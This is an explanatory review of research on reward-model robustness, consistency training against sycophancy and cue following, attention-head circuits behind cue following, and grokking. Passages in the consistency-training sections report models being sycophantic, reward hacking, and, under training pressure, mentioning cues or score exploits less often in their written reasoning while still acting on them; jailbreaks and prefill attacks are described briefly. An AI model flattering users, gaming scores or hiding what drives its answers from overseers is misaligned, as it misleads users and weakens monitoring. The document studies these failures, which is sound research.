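For a language model, rewording an answer without changing its meaning is roughly equivalent to a rotation, and it should not affect a reward model's score. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two kinds of reward model that start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs of preferred and rejected answers with the same loss. They differ only in how they compute the reward.

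An explicit reward model computes the reward u·h, where h is the language model's internal representation of the prompt and answer, and u is a learned vector. An implicit reward model uses the probability that the language model assigns to the answer. Its reward is β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π(y) is the current probability of answer y, π₀(y) is its probability before training, and β is a constant. Direct preference optimization, a common way of fine-tuning chatbots on human preferences, trains a language model through this implicit reward.

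In a controlled test, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four answers that agreed and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly, even on new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, so they almost always preferred the answers that disagreed.

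A one-word example explains part of this result. Suppose we train a model to prefer "Yes" to "No" and change only the final layer. In the implicit model, this layer has separate weights for each word, so training raises the score of "Yes" and lowers that of "No" but leaves the scores of "Sure" and "Nope" unchanged. Their probabilities change only because all probabilities must sum to 1, which multiplies both by the same factor. Both words started with a reward of zero, so they remain tied however long training continues. In the explicit model, each step moves u in the direction of h(Yes) − h(No). If pretraining gave "Sure" a representation similar to that of "Yes", and "Nope" one similar to that of "No", the model will correctly rank "Sure" above "Nope".

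With longer answers, the result can be worse than a tie. Training that makes the words of a preferred answer more probable takes probability away from other words that would fit in the same places. A paraphrase often uses those other words, so its reward can fall. Lowering the probability of a rejected answer can similarly raise the reward of its paraphrases.

Razin and colleagues also trained reward models from six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on larger datasets. The table shows the average share of answer pairs that each kind of reward model ranked correctly.

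| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics with different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

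The explicit models handled rewording better in both settings, but the implicit models did better when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code. The choice of output therefore affected which differences a model could ignore, but neither choice was more robust in every respect. One rival explanation for the implicit models' weaknesses is that they have to learn to produce good answers as well as judge them. A test of this explanation used the task of finding a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. The implicit model ranked over 99% of test pairs correctly but could not generate a single valid route.

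This is good evidence that something other than the training signal can determine an invariance in a language model. It leaves open whether training data could have supplied the same invariance, because neither model in the controlled test was trained on the paraphrases.

### From rotations to honesty

Rotations are an unusually favourable case for learning invariance from data, because a developer can generate as many rotated examples as needed and always knows the correct label. Even so, single networks often became less invariant on unfamiliar inputs. A developer can't list every way users reveal what they hope to hear, so there is at least as much reason to expect that a chatbot trained to ignore those hopes will do so less reliably in cases its training didn't cover.

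In other respects, the comparison may be too pessimistic. Large language models train on far more varied data than a network that has seen only digits, so fewer inputs are unfamiliar to them. Developers also rarely need exact invariance from a chatbot, which can phrase its answers differently for different users as long as it doesn't change its judgement of the facts to please them. However, a low average error is less reassuring for a chatbot than for a system that sorts photographs, because users can keep rewording a request until they find one that gets the response they want.

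Better experiments could largely answer this question for geometric symmetries. Brehmer and colleagues controlled data and compute but didn't test scenes unlike those in training, while Gruver and colleagues tested unfamiliar images but used existing models whose data and compute varied. A combined study would train matched equivariant and augmented networks on several tasks, with compute well above 10¹⁹ operations, and measure their real training time and their equivariance error on unfamiliar inputs. If the augmented networks' error kept falling towards that of the equivariant ones, the case for relying on data would be much stronger. If it levelled off, exact symmetry would offer a benefit that scale doesn't.

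No network has exactly invariant dispositions that could serve as a standard, but researchers could still compare designs by extending the reward-model experiment. They could add several kinds of paraphrase to the training data and test on kinds left out, such as translation or a change of tone. If explicit and implicit reward models became equally robust as the number of kinds grew, varied data would have eliminated the effect of the design difference on robustness. Researchers could test sycophancy the same way, replacing the paraphrases with different ways of hinting at the desired answer.

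## Does training on outputs remove an internal sensitivity or mask it?

Several research teams have used consistency training to teach chatbots to ignore hints about the answer a user hopes for, and some have then looked inside the models to see what changed. They altered prompts by adding a cue, meaning text that points to an answer without giving evidence for it. Training removes the sensitivity if the cue no longer has any internal route to the answer, and masks it if the route survives and the cue can affect the answer again under conditions that training didn't cover. Either outcome can produce good scores on the kind of prompt used in training, because a model that ignores the cue in sampled prompts may still respond to it in others, and its internal states may still differ when the cue is present.

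### One pair of prompts, four losses

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) includes an example question about the product of −8 and −4, with the options A (−4), B (4), C (32, the correct answer) and D (−32). The clean prompt contains only the question and its options. The cued prompt adds an opening statement from the user that B seems the best solution. Four methods penalize the difference between a model's responses to these two prompts, each using a different measure of that difference.

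Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) works on output tokens, the words and word fragments that the model writes. The model first answers the clean prompt, say with C. Fine-tuning then raises the probability of C after the cued prompt by minimizing −ln π(C | cued prompt). The loss is 1.20 when that probability is 0.3 and 0.11 when it is 0.9. Because the target is the model's own answer, a model that answered the clean prompt with A would learn to answer the cued prompt with A.

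Activation consistency training (ACT) works on activations. A frozen copy of the original model processes the clean prompt, and the loss is the average of

‖h(cued) − h₀(clean)‖²

over all layers and shared positions, where h₀ is the frozen copy's activation and h the trained model's. If the activations at one position are (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (2, 3) on the cued one, that position contributes 4. The average covers only the text that both prompts share at the end. Here that is the whole question, because the cue comes first.

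Attention consistency training (AttCT) works on attention patterns. A transformer has many attention heads, each of which draws information from earlier tokens using weights that sum to 1. Suppose that at the end of the clean prompt, one head gives a weight of 0.6 to the letter C, 0.2 to the letter B and 0.2 to the rest of the question, and that the cue swaps the weights on C and B. AttCT measures this change by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each pattern from their midpoint. Here it is about 0.10.

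Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) samples many answers to each prompt and counts how often the model gives the cued letter. If the rate is p with the cue and p₀ without it, each answer to the cued prompt earns a reward of

r = −(p − p₀)(T − p),

where T is 1 if the answer is B and 0 otherwise. With rates of 40% and 5%, an answer of B earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other answer earns 0.14. Reinforcement learning therefore makes B less common until the two rates match, at which point every reward is zero.

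BCT and RMCT are behavioural training because their signals depend only on outputs. ACT and AttCT score the learner's own internal states, unlike the experiments with lie-detecting probes. Comparing the four methods therefore tests whether training on internal states achieves something that training on outputs can't.

### Gains against sycophancy and other failures

Before training anything with ACT, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested whether matching activations could help at all. Using a method called activation patching, they recorded Gemma 2 2B's activations on clean prompts and inserted them, at every layer and position, while the model processed the cued versions. The model then avoided sycophancy on 86% of questions, up from 49%. Patching only one middle layer raised the figure from 49% to 65%. ACT trains the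 weights to produce a similar effect without patching.

In four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally well and did not harm accuracy on ordinary exam questions. BCT worked better against jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text designed to get past a model's refusals.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, introduced AttCT and a related method that matches activations in the transformer's feed-forward layers. Both beat BCT on sycophancy, averaged over five models, but only BCT did well on every new threat tested. When users rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers many times in a row, the model began to write text resembling distress. BCT nearly eliminated such text, while ACT, AttCT and the feed-forward method all increased it. BCT also fully blocked attacks in which someone writes the opening words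 of the model's answer. The other three methods' losses were too degenerate to train the model against these attacks.

One of these results is good evidence for behavioural training. A model given a series of innocuous biographical facts can adopt the identity of the person they describe. After BCT trained Gemma to ignore such facts about Hitler, the model also stopped adopting the identities of 43 other figures who had not appeared in that training. Consistency training can therefore generalize well beyond its examples, at least across people.

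### Less mention of a cue that still works

Many chatbots write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs that something improper influenced the answer. BCT can make this reasoning less informative. It trains the model to reproduce a complete response to a prompt with no cue, so any mention of the cue counts as an error.

In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this side effect in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B. They trained the models on one type of cue, an argument for a wrong option, and tested them on six. On questions where the cue still switched the answer to the cued option, BCT substantially reduced how often the models mentioned the cue, even for types of cue absent from training.

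The researchers designed RMCT to avoid this by basing its reward only on the chosen letter, not on the reasoning. On the five types of cue left out of training, RMCT reduced cue following at least as much as BCT did, and it did not significantly reduce mentions of any of the five. It did reduce GPT OSS's mentions of the trained cue, so a reward based only on answers can still affect the reasoning a model writes before answering.

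Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a similar effect in a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Terms related to exploiting flaws in the scoring became 61% less frequent, while signs of the exploits rose by 26%. The share of exploits the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

### A circuit that pretraining builds

A model's written reasoning is only indirect evidence of what happens inside it. To test whether the route from cue to answer survives training, researchers first had to find that route. In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), Gupta, Zhang and Jin found it by patching individual attention heads. For the multiplication question, they would run the model on the clean prompt and record one head's output at the final position, where the answer begins. They would then run the cued prompt, replace that head's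 output at the same position with the recorded one, and let the later layers finish the calculation. If the answer changes from B back to C, the head was carrying the cue's influence. Patching randomly chosen heads shows how often any disturbance of this size would have the same effect.

In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, patching eight attention heads together reversed 69% to 92% of the answer changes that cues had caused. Random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. The same heads handled four types of cue, including a user's suggestion and a fake earlier answer attributed to the model. Some, called readers, attend mostly to the letter of the cued option. Others, called writers, carry much of the cue's effect on the answer. These heads form a circuit, a small set of components that performs one function. The finding is limited to multiple-choice questions, and the circuit played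 only a modest role in sycophancy when models answered freely. In one larger model, the effect was spread over more heads.

The circuit already exists in pretrained models, although developers often blame sycophancy on training with human ratings because raters can prefer agreement. Most pretrained models follow cues when a question appears as plain text. In a chat format, they rarely answer correctly even without a cue, so a cue has few correct answers to change. The query and output weights of these heads help determine where they attend and what they pass on. Copying those weights from the pretrained model into the finished chatbot barely changed its cue following, so alignment training had not stored the behaviour in them.

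Fine-tuning the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a cue, was enough to bring the behaviour into the chat format. The model then followed cues at least as often as a version that other developers had fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Even 200 programming examples had about the same effect. Nothing in this data rewarded agreement with the user. The sensitivity came from the starting weights, and the examples only extended it to a new format.

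Later training could still strengthen the sensitivity. In two families of models with public intermediate checkpoints, the final stage of reinforcement learning increased the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons, 11 of them statistically significant. The increase is more surprising because that stage rewarded answers that a program could check. When the researchers swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the models from before and after this stage, the effect of a user's suggestion moved 61% to 73% of the way to the other model's level.

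### All four methods on the same questions

Gupta and colleagues then measured what consistency training does to the circuit. They trained the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with each of the four methods on the same 1,213 questions. Every training cue was a user's suggestion placed before the question. The team wrote down its predictions before each experiment, and 14 of the 27 scored predictions held, though several passed or failed within the margin of error.

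For the questions that each model answered correctly without a cue, the table shows how often a cue naming a wrong option changed the answer to that option. The other cues are five types that did not appear in training.

| | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, other cues | Llama, trained cue | Llama, other cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49% | 55% | 56% | 42% |
| BCT | 12% | 42% | 35% | 42% |
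| ACT | 24% | 48% | 24% | 33% |
| AttCT | 26% | 49% | 27% | 35% |
| RMCT | 9% | 28% | 4% | 19% |

Every method weakened the trained cue's effect, and RMCT, which uses only outputs, transferred best to the other cues. On Gemma, however, much of that advantage came from a preference for the letter D, which Gemma chose on 54% of clean questions after RMCT. A model that always answers D gives the cued letter equally often with and without the cue, so it satisfies the rate-matching reward perfectly while ignoring the question. At the five largest of the seven step sizes tested, Gemma collapsed into giving nearly the same response every time. The invariance penalty that Moskalev and colleagues applied to rotated digits caused a milder form of this problem by also making the network less sensitive to useful information.

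To correct for this preference, Gupta and colleagues shifted the original Gemma's answers towards the same letters and measured RMCT's improvement from that baseline. RMCT's advantage over BCT on the other cues mostly disappeared, though it kept a clear lead on Llama. RMCT used 256 sampled answers per question, and each method used the settings its designers chose, so the ranking may partly reflect those choices.

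#### Correct cues lose their influence too

Users are sometimes right, so a good fix would teach a model to resist wrong suggestions and still accept correct ones. The researchers took questions that a model answered wrongly without a suggestion, then suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, Llama followed the correct suggestion on 66% of these questions and the wrong one on 57%. After ACT, it followed them on 18% and 15%. The other methods gave similar results. Across the four methods and two models, the drop for correct suggestions ranged from 2 percentage points smaller than the drop for wrong ones to 7 points larger.

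The RMCT reward can discourage a correct answer because a cue made it more common. Suppose a user correctly suggests C, and the suggestion raises the rate of C from 60% to 90%. Answering C then gets a reward of −0.3 × 0.1 = −0.03, while every wrong answer gets 0.27. The other three losses also reach their minimum when the model ignores the cue. In addition, about 80% of the training cues named a wrong option, so training gave little incentive to follow any of them.

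Gupta and colleagues tried two versions of BCT whose targets depended on whether the cue was correct. Neither taught the models to tell correct cues from incorrect ones, and both mostly weakened the whole effect.

#### The position of the cue

The researchers next moved the cue within the prompt. For each of three positions, the table shows the share of each model's original tendency to follow wrong cues that training removed. A negative number means the trained model followed wrong cues more often than the original did.

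| | Before the question | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95.1% | 40.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemma, ACT | 92.0% | 12.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91.2% | 6.4% | 2.5% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92.4% | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| Llama, BCT | 72.0% | −15.2% | −20.7% |
| Llama, ACT | 92.5% | 9.5% | 7.1% |
| Llama, AttCT | 92.0% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| Llama, RMCT | 97.3% | 74.7% | 61.5% |

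Gemma's preference for D again explains much of its RMCT figures. Under a stricter count that corrects for this preference, RMCT removed only 18% just after the options and 10% at the end. Llama's RMCT is the one clear exception to the pattern. Wording mattered much less than position, since phrases that never appeared in training lost about as much influence as phrases that did when they came before the options.

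Varying the position of the cues during training helps. When BCT's training cues appeared at four positions, the fix also worked for cues at the end of the prompt in both models, but on Llama it became only half as effective for cues before the question.

Another version of BCT reduced the dependence on position without any new positions in the data. The standard version also trained the model to predict the prompt, so most of its loss came from the questions. The other version computed the loss only on the response, and it removed 85% of Gemma's cue following when the cue came at the end of the prompt, even though every cue in training came at the start. This version also used a larger step size and left out some general instruction data, so the experiment can't show which change was responsible. But the range of cues in the data was the same, so something in the training procedure determined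 how far the invariance extended.

#### What patching found after training

Cues still caused some errors in the trained models, and Gupta and colleagues patched the circuit's heads to test whether those errors still depended on the circuit. Patching corrected 59.8% to 91.0% of them, depending on the method and model, compared with at most 12.1% for random heads. In the original models, the same patches had corrected 81.8% on Gemma and 65.0% on Llama. If training had removed the circuit, the remaining errors would have had another cause, and patching these heads would have corrected few of them.

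Most of the remaining errors involved cues absent from training, and nobody would expect the circuit to change much for those. But patching also corrected 72% to 97% of the errors caused by the trained cue. Some of those percentages are based on few errors, in one case only five.

To find where training had corrected the model, the researchers copied attention weights from a trained model into the original, one block of layers at a time. For ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two blocks before the circuit reproduced 49% to 73% of the corrected answers, while copying the layers after it reproduced at most 8%. These methods therefore seem to reduce what reaches the circuit but leave it able to act on what still gets through. Attention in Gemma fits this account. On questions that ACT or AttCT had fixed, early reader heads attended about a fifth less to the cue, while on questions where the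 cue still worked, their attention fell by 2% or less. This comparison is only a correlation. The researchers couldn't use the copying test on RMCT because RMCT also changes weights outside the attention layers.

Irpan and colleagues and Gautam and colleagues had both concluded that BCT finds a different internal solution from the methods that match activations. They may be right, since they measured things other than this circuit. But ACT and AttCT, like BCT, weakened correct cues, depended on the cue's position and left the circuit in use. This counts against the claim that acting on internals is enough. A loss on internal states constrains them only on the sampled prompts, just as a loss on outputs constrains answers only on those prompts. The result doesn't count against building properties into an architecture, since those properties hold for every input.

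### When the starting model is already sycophantic

Consistency training uses the model's response to the clean prompt as its target, so it can't improve on that response. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when the target is bad. They fine-tuned open models to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT.

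In the sycophantic models, ACT increased sycophancy by an average of 18.8 percentage points. BCT increased it by 10.0, but the direction of the change varied too much between runs for the result to be statistically significant. Both methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test or score), ACT by 55.2 points and BCT by 48.5.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens whatever a model does reliably and weakens what it does erratically. Their sycophantic models followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while their reward-hacking models used many different tricks. The models that Irpan and colleagues trained usually answered clean prompts honestly, which explains why the same methods helped them.

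The effect also depended on how the starting weights had been trained. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in base versions of Llama 3.1 but lowered it by only 0.2 points in instruction-tuned versions.

### What would count as removal

Other kinds of training also leave unwanted mechanisms in place. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that direct preference optimization made a model less toxic by bypassing the mechanism behind the toxic text without removing it. Pandey reported in 2026 that alignment training masks a circuit shared by sycophancy and lying but doesn't remove it.

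To show that training had removed a model's sensitivity to cues, researchers would have to show that cues no longer change its answers, even at new positions and in new forms, and that patching the circuit corrects no more of the remaining errors than patching random heads. A more demanding test would reverse the patch by recording the circuit's output on a cued prompt in the original model and inserting it into the trained model's run on the clean prompt. If the answer to the multiplication question changed from C to B, the later layers would still be responding to the cue's signal. Models trained with ACT or AttCT would probably fail this test, since their improvement comes mainly from layers before the circuit.

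The change should also survive further training on unrelated data. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned their models for 125 steps on ordinary instructions, and all of them followed the trained cue more often afterward. On Gemma, the four methods lost between 19% and 45% of their improvement. But the original model also became more sensitive, and the loss was indistinguishable from zero after that increase was subtracted, so the experiment doesn't show a masked sensitivity returning. Editing weights directly doesn't guarantee removal either, because a persona can survive edits meant to delete it.

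Completely removing a model's sensitivity to cues may be the wrong goal, because a model whose answers couldn't be influenced by a user's suggestion couldn't benefit from a correct one. Developers would prefer a model that weighs a suggestion according to the evidence for it, and a different training signal may come closer to producing one. Wang and colleagues (2026), cited by Gupta and colleagues, used reinforcement learning with cues that were right half the time, and rewarded correct answers whether or not the cue was right. Their models kept their performance when the cue named the correct answer.

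## What grokking shows about initialization and weight decay

Small networks trained on arithmetic sometimes memorize the answers to every training question and learn the general rule only much later. Researchers call the delayed jump in test accuracy grokking. Because the training data stay the same throughout, grokking is useful for studying what else affects whether a network memorizes or generalizes when both solutions fit the data. Most explanations involve the size of the initial weights, weight decay, or both.

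### From memorized answers to a rule

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in the blanks in tables of operations such as division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock. Each number appeared as an unrelated symbol, so the network could only learn from the equations how numbers relate. Trained on half of the division table, a network reached nearly perfect accuracy on those equations within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half improved little for about 100,000 steps and took almost a million to become nearly perfect.

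Smaller training sets lengthened the delay. When networks trained on roughly 25% to 30% of a table for combining permutations of five objects, removing one percentage point of the table from the training data raised the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%. With much larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose more closely together.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a one-layer transformer computes once it can add modulo 113. The network converts each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, where k is a whole number, and stores the angle's sine and cosine. It combines these into the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b. Each possible answer c then gets the score

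cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which is 1 when c is correct. For 100 + 20, the correct answer is 7, because a + b − c is then 113 and the angle is a whole number of turns. With a single value of k, some wrong answer would always score 0.998. The network adds the scores for five values of k, which have different near misses, so the correct answer stands out.

The loss rose considerably when the researchers deleted any of these five components from the output, and fell by 70% when they deleted everything else. Other architectures can solve the same problem differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes earlier findings that one-layer networks without attention use far more frequencies than one-layer transformers do.

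Nanda and colleagues tracked the five components during training and found that the network had developed the rule well before test accuracy jumped. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorized answers and did not use these components. Over the next 8,000 passes, it gradually built the rule while its test loss stayed flat. Test accuracy rose sharply only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed the memorized answers.

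### What the loss still rewards at 100% accuracy

Both solutions answer every training question correctly, so their training accuracy is the same, but their losses can differ. These classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, the same −ln p that BCT minimizes, where p is now the probability of the correct answer. This loss keeps falling as p rises from 90% towards 100%, even though accuracy doesn't change. Gradient descent therefore keeps raising the scores of correct answers, which usually requires larger weights, while weight decay shrinks the weights.

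*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) argues that this conflict favours the general rule. In the paper, a circuit is efficient if it produces high scores from small weights. Memorizing another example requires larger weights, but a rule that already covers the example needs no change. With enough training data, the rule is therefore more efficient, and the network shifts weight to it from the memorized answers. The delay occurs because the network learns the rule more slowly than it memorizes.

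On this account, the training signal and the inductive bias together determine which solution a network learns. The loss rewards confident predictions, weight decay penalizes the large weights that confidence requires, and the amount of data determines whether memorizing or generalizing can reach the same confidence with smaller weights. Below some critical amount of data, memorizing should need smaller weights. Varma and colleagues tested this by further training networks that had already generalized on a much smaller part of the same data. The networks went back to memorizing and their test accuracy collapsed, though nothing in the remaining data contradicted the general rule. Near the critical size, a network could settle on a mixture of the two solutions, in one case with a test accuracy of 83%.

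### Lazy and rich training

A second account begins with the initial weights, w₀. For small enough changes in the weights, a network's output is almost a linear function of them:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀).

In the lazy regime, the weights move so little that this approximation holds throughout training. The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) then acts as a fixed list of features, and training only changes how the model combines them. In the rich regime, the weights move far enough to change the features.

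Large initial weights favour the lazy regime because a tiny relative change in them can fit the data. Suppose a model gives a feature x the coefficient u² − v², with both u and v starting at α, and a coefficient of 1 fits the data. Gradient descent with very small steps moves u only to 8.03 and v to 7.97 when α = 8, but it moves u to 1.0 and v to 0.01 when α = 0.1.

The output's sensitivity to u is 2ux, so it barely changes in the first case and grows tenfold in the second. When a model with many features starts with small weights, it learns the features that are useful early in training faster than the rest and comes to rely on only a few. With large initial weights, every feature keeps nearly the same sensitivity, and training spreads the fit across many of them.

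If the lazy solution fits the training data but generalizes badly, and the network later enters the rich regime, the result looks like grokking.

### How long the switch takes

Weight decay can move a network from one regime to the other by shrinking its weights. Acting alone, decay of strength λ changes a weight at the rate −λw, so a weight that starts at α follows

w(t) = αe^(−λt).

It reaches an ordinary scale of 1 when αe^(−λt) = 1, which gives a delay of t = ln(α)/λ.

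| Initial scale α | Delay with λ = 0.01 | Delay with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69 | 7 |
| 8 | 208 | 21 |
| 100 | 461 | 46 |

The delay is inversely proportional to λ but grows only slowly with α. It is measured in continuous time. In practice, each step of size η multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, as in the update rule that *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) analyses, so the number of steps is roughly the delay divided by η. With the settings that Nanda and colleagues used, η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the delay would be about 2,080 steps for weights that started at a scale of 8.

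The estimate leaves out the loss, which is reasonable once the network fits its training data and the remaining gradients are small. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves a version of this for linear regression with weight decay. The part of the weights that affects the training outputs settles quickly, while the rest shrinks only through decay, as in the earlier two-weight model.

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) proves that the switch is sharp and happens close to this time. The theorems cover classification and regression in networks where multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. For any small positive c, the network still makes the predictions of a lazy model at time (1 − c)ln(α)/λ, but by time (1 + c)ln(α)/λ it has reached a solution that meets the first-order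 conditions for fitting the data with the smallest weights. With c = 0.1, α = 8 and λ = 0.01, those times would be 187 and 229.

The theorems hold in the limit of very large α and correspondingly small λ, so they don't guarantee these particular numbers. The first-order conditions also don't ensure that the weights are the smallest possible. One of the paper's experiments trained a model on 5% of the entries in a 97-by-97 multiplication table. The lazy solution fills every unseen entry with zero, while the small-weight solution recovers the whole table. The model fitted the visible entries in about 10 steps, and its error on the unseen entries dropped after about a million. With the experiment's settings (α = 10, λ = 0.0001 and η = 0.1), the simple formula gives 230,000 steps, about a quarter of the observed number.

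The same theory predicts that weight decay can make generalization worse. Lyu and colleagues constructed a task where the lazy solution was the right one, and the network reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data. With further training, its test accuracy fell to nearly 50%. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) describes problems where the smallest weights that fit the data only memorize them. On these problems, large initial weights and a little decay therefore produce an abrupt change in test error but not a good solution. Weight decay favours small weights, which generalize well only when the true rule can be represented with smaller weights than the alternatives.

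### Does grokking need weight decay?

Early evidence was mixed on whether grokking depends on weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalized without weight decay or some other regularizer. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and attributed it to the size of the weights. Yet Power and colleagues had turned weight decay off for their million-step run on division. In their other experiments, weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalize, compared with most alternatives.

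In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) then produced clear counterexamples. Their two-layer network, trained on addition modulo 23 by plain gradient descent without weight decay, grokked even though its weights grew during training. They controlled laziness by multiplying the network's output by a constant, which doesn't change the size of the initial weights. A large constant makes training lazy because small changes in the weights then have large effects on the output. Reducing the constant made grokking disappear on handwritten digits and in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. Large initial weights therefore seem to matter because they are one way to make training lazy.

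Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, analysed training with very small weight decay λ. The weights first follow almost the same path as they would without decay, until they fit the data. After a time of order 1/λ, they drift towards smaller weights while still fitting the data. Boursier and colleagues accept that classification can show grokking without decay, but write that, to the best of their knowledge, regression can't. This difference makes sense if the first solution fits the data exactly, because squared error and its gradient are then zero, whereas cross-entropy never quite reaches zero and keeps changing the weights.

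But Kumar and colleagues' main example is a regression task without weight decay. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, help explain how both groups can be partly right. They prove that grokking can occur with squared error and without weight decay, in a model with one weak feature that determines the label and many noise features that don't. In one experiment, the model had 400 examples and 360 noise features. The noise features could explain about 90% of the variation in the training labels, which is enough for high training accuracy. The remaining error still produced a gradient, so the model slowly learned the weak feature, and test accuracy rose late.

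When there are more noise features than examples, the noise can fit every label exactly. This leaves almost no gradient for the true feature, and in Gning and Dohmatob's analysis of this case, test accuracy ends at chance. So regression doesn't always need weight decay, because memorization may leave some error for the loss to correct. When memorization leaves no error, something other than the loss has to move the weights. Weight decay doesn't help in this model, because it also shrinks the true feature's coefficient.

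Too much weight decay can prevent generalization even when the loss still provides a gradient. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, the true feature's final contribution is 1 − λ/(εq), or zero if that is negative, where λ is the decay strength, ε is the feature's strength and q is the share of label variation that noise can't explain. With ε = 0.01 and q = 0.1, a λ of 0.0001 gives a contribution of 0.9, and a λ of 0.001 eliminates it. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) found a similar pattern in networks with 12,000 parameters trained on addition modulo 10. The share of runs that grokked was 20% with no decay, 27% with a decay of 0.01, 90% with 0.1 and zero with 1.0. The strength that is too much varies between networks. *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo, 2024) found that larger networks trained on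 addition modulo 97 generalized sooner with a decay of 2, twice the strength at which none of the smaller networks grokked, but failed to generalize with a decay of 10.

Weight decay is best understood as one way for a network to leave a solution that its initial weights made easy to reach. It often makes the switch to a generalizing solution faster and more abrupt. Lyu and colleagues' modular-addition network eventually generalized perfectly without weight decay too, but its test accuracy rose gradually.

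### Varied data against a shortcut

Data can have some of the same effects. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers to complete patterns of arbitrary tokens. A prompt might be "cup tree tree lamp road", where the first three words show that the second item repeats, so the answer is "road". If the first three words were "cup tree cup", the answer would be "lamp".

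Li and Webb then added a shortcut. During training, half of the tokens could appear only as the first item of a pattern and the other half only as the second. A model could now get every training example right by learning which tokens belonged to which group, without comparing any of them. At test time they swapped the groups, so the shortcut gave wrong answers while the rule still worked.

Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed this test, but those with much larger vocabularies passed, even though the shortcut fitted all of their training data too. A network without attention also passed with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, so the result did not depend on the transformer's design. None of these models used weight decay, though the transformers and the network without attention used dropout, a regularizer that randomly switches off some activations during training.

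This is strong evidence for broad training, because the shortcut was consistent with the training labels and no example penalized it. A likely explanation is that a model has to learn the shortcut one token at a time, like the arbitrary labels discussed earlier, so a larger vocabulary makes the shortcut harder to learn than the rule. Varma and colleagues explain the effect of larger training sets similarly, but in terms of the larger weights needed to memorize more examples.

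Li and Webb also examined the models' internals in versions of the task without the shortcut. They edited the activations that represented one pattern to match the other, and counted how often the answer changed accordingly. It did so on 5% of prompts in models with 100 tokens and on nearly all prompts in models with 500 or more. When they increased the number of patterns from two to ten, the rate for models with 100 tokens rose to 95%.

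These measurements came from when accuracy first reached 95%. When the researchers kept training the models with small vocabularies, the edits suddenly began to work long after accuracy had levelled off. The switch resembles grokking, except that ordinary test accuracy was already high. The delay also depended on model size. With a 50-token vocabulary, a model with half a million parameters used the pattern-based mechanism as soon as it became accurate. A model with 86 million parameters reached high accuracy sooner but took about 6.5 times as long again to develop the mechanism.

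### Grokking in language models

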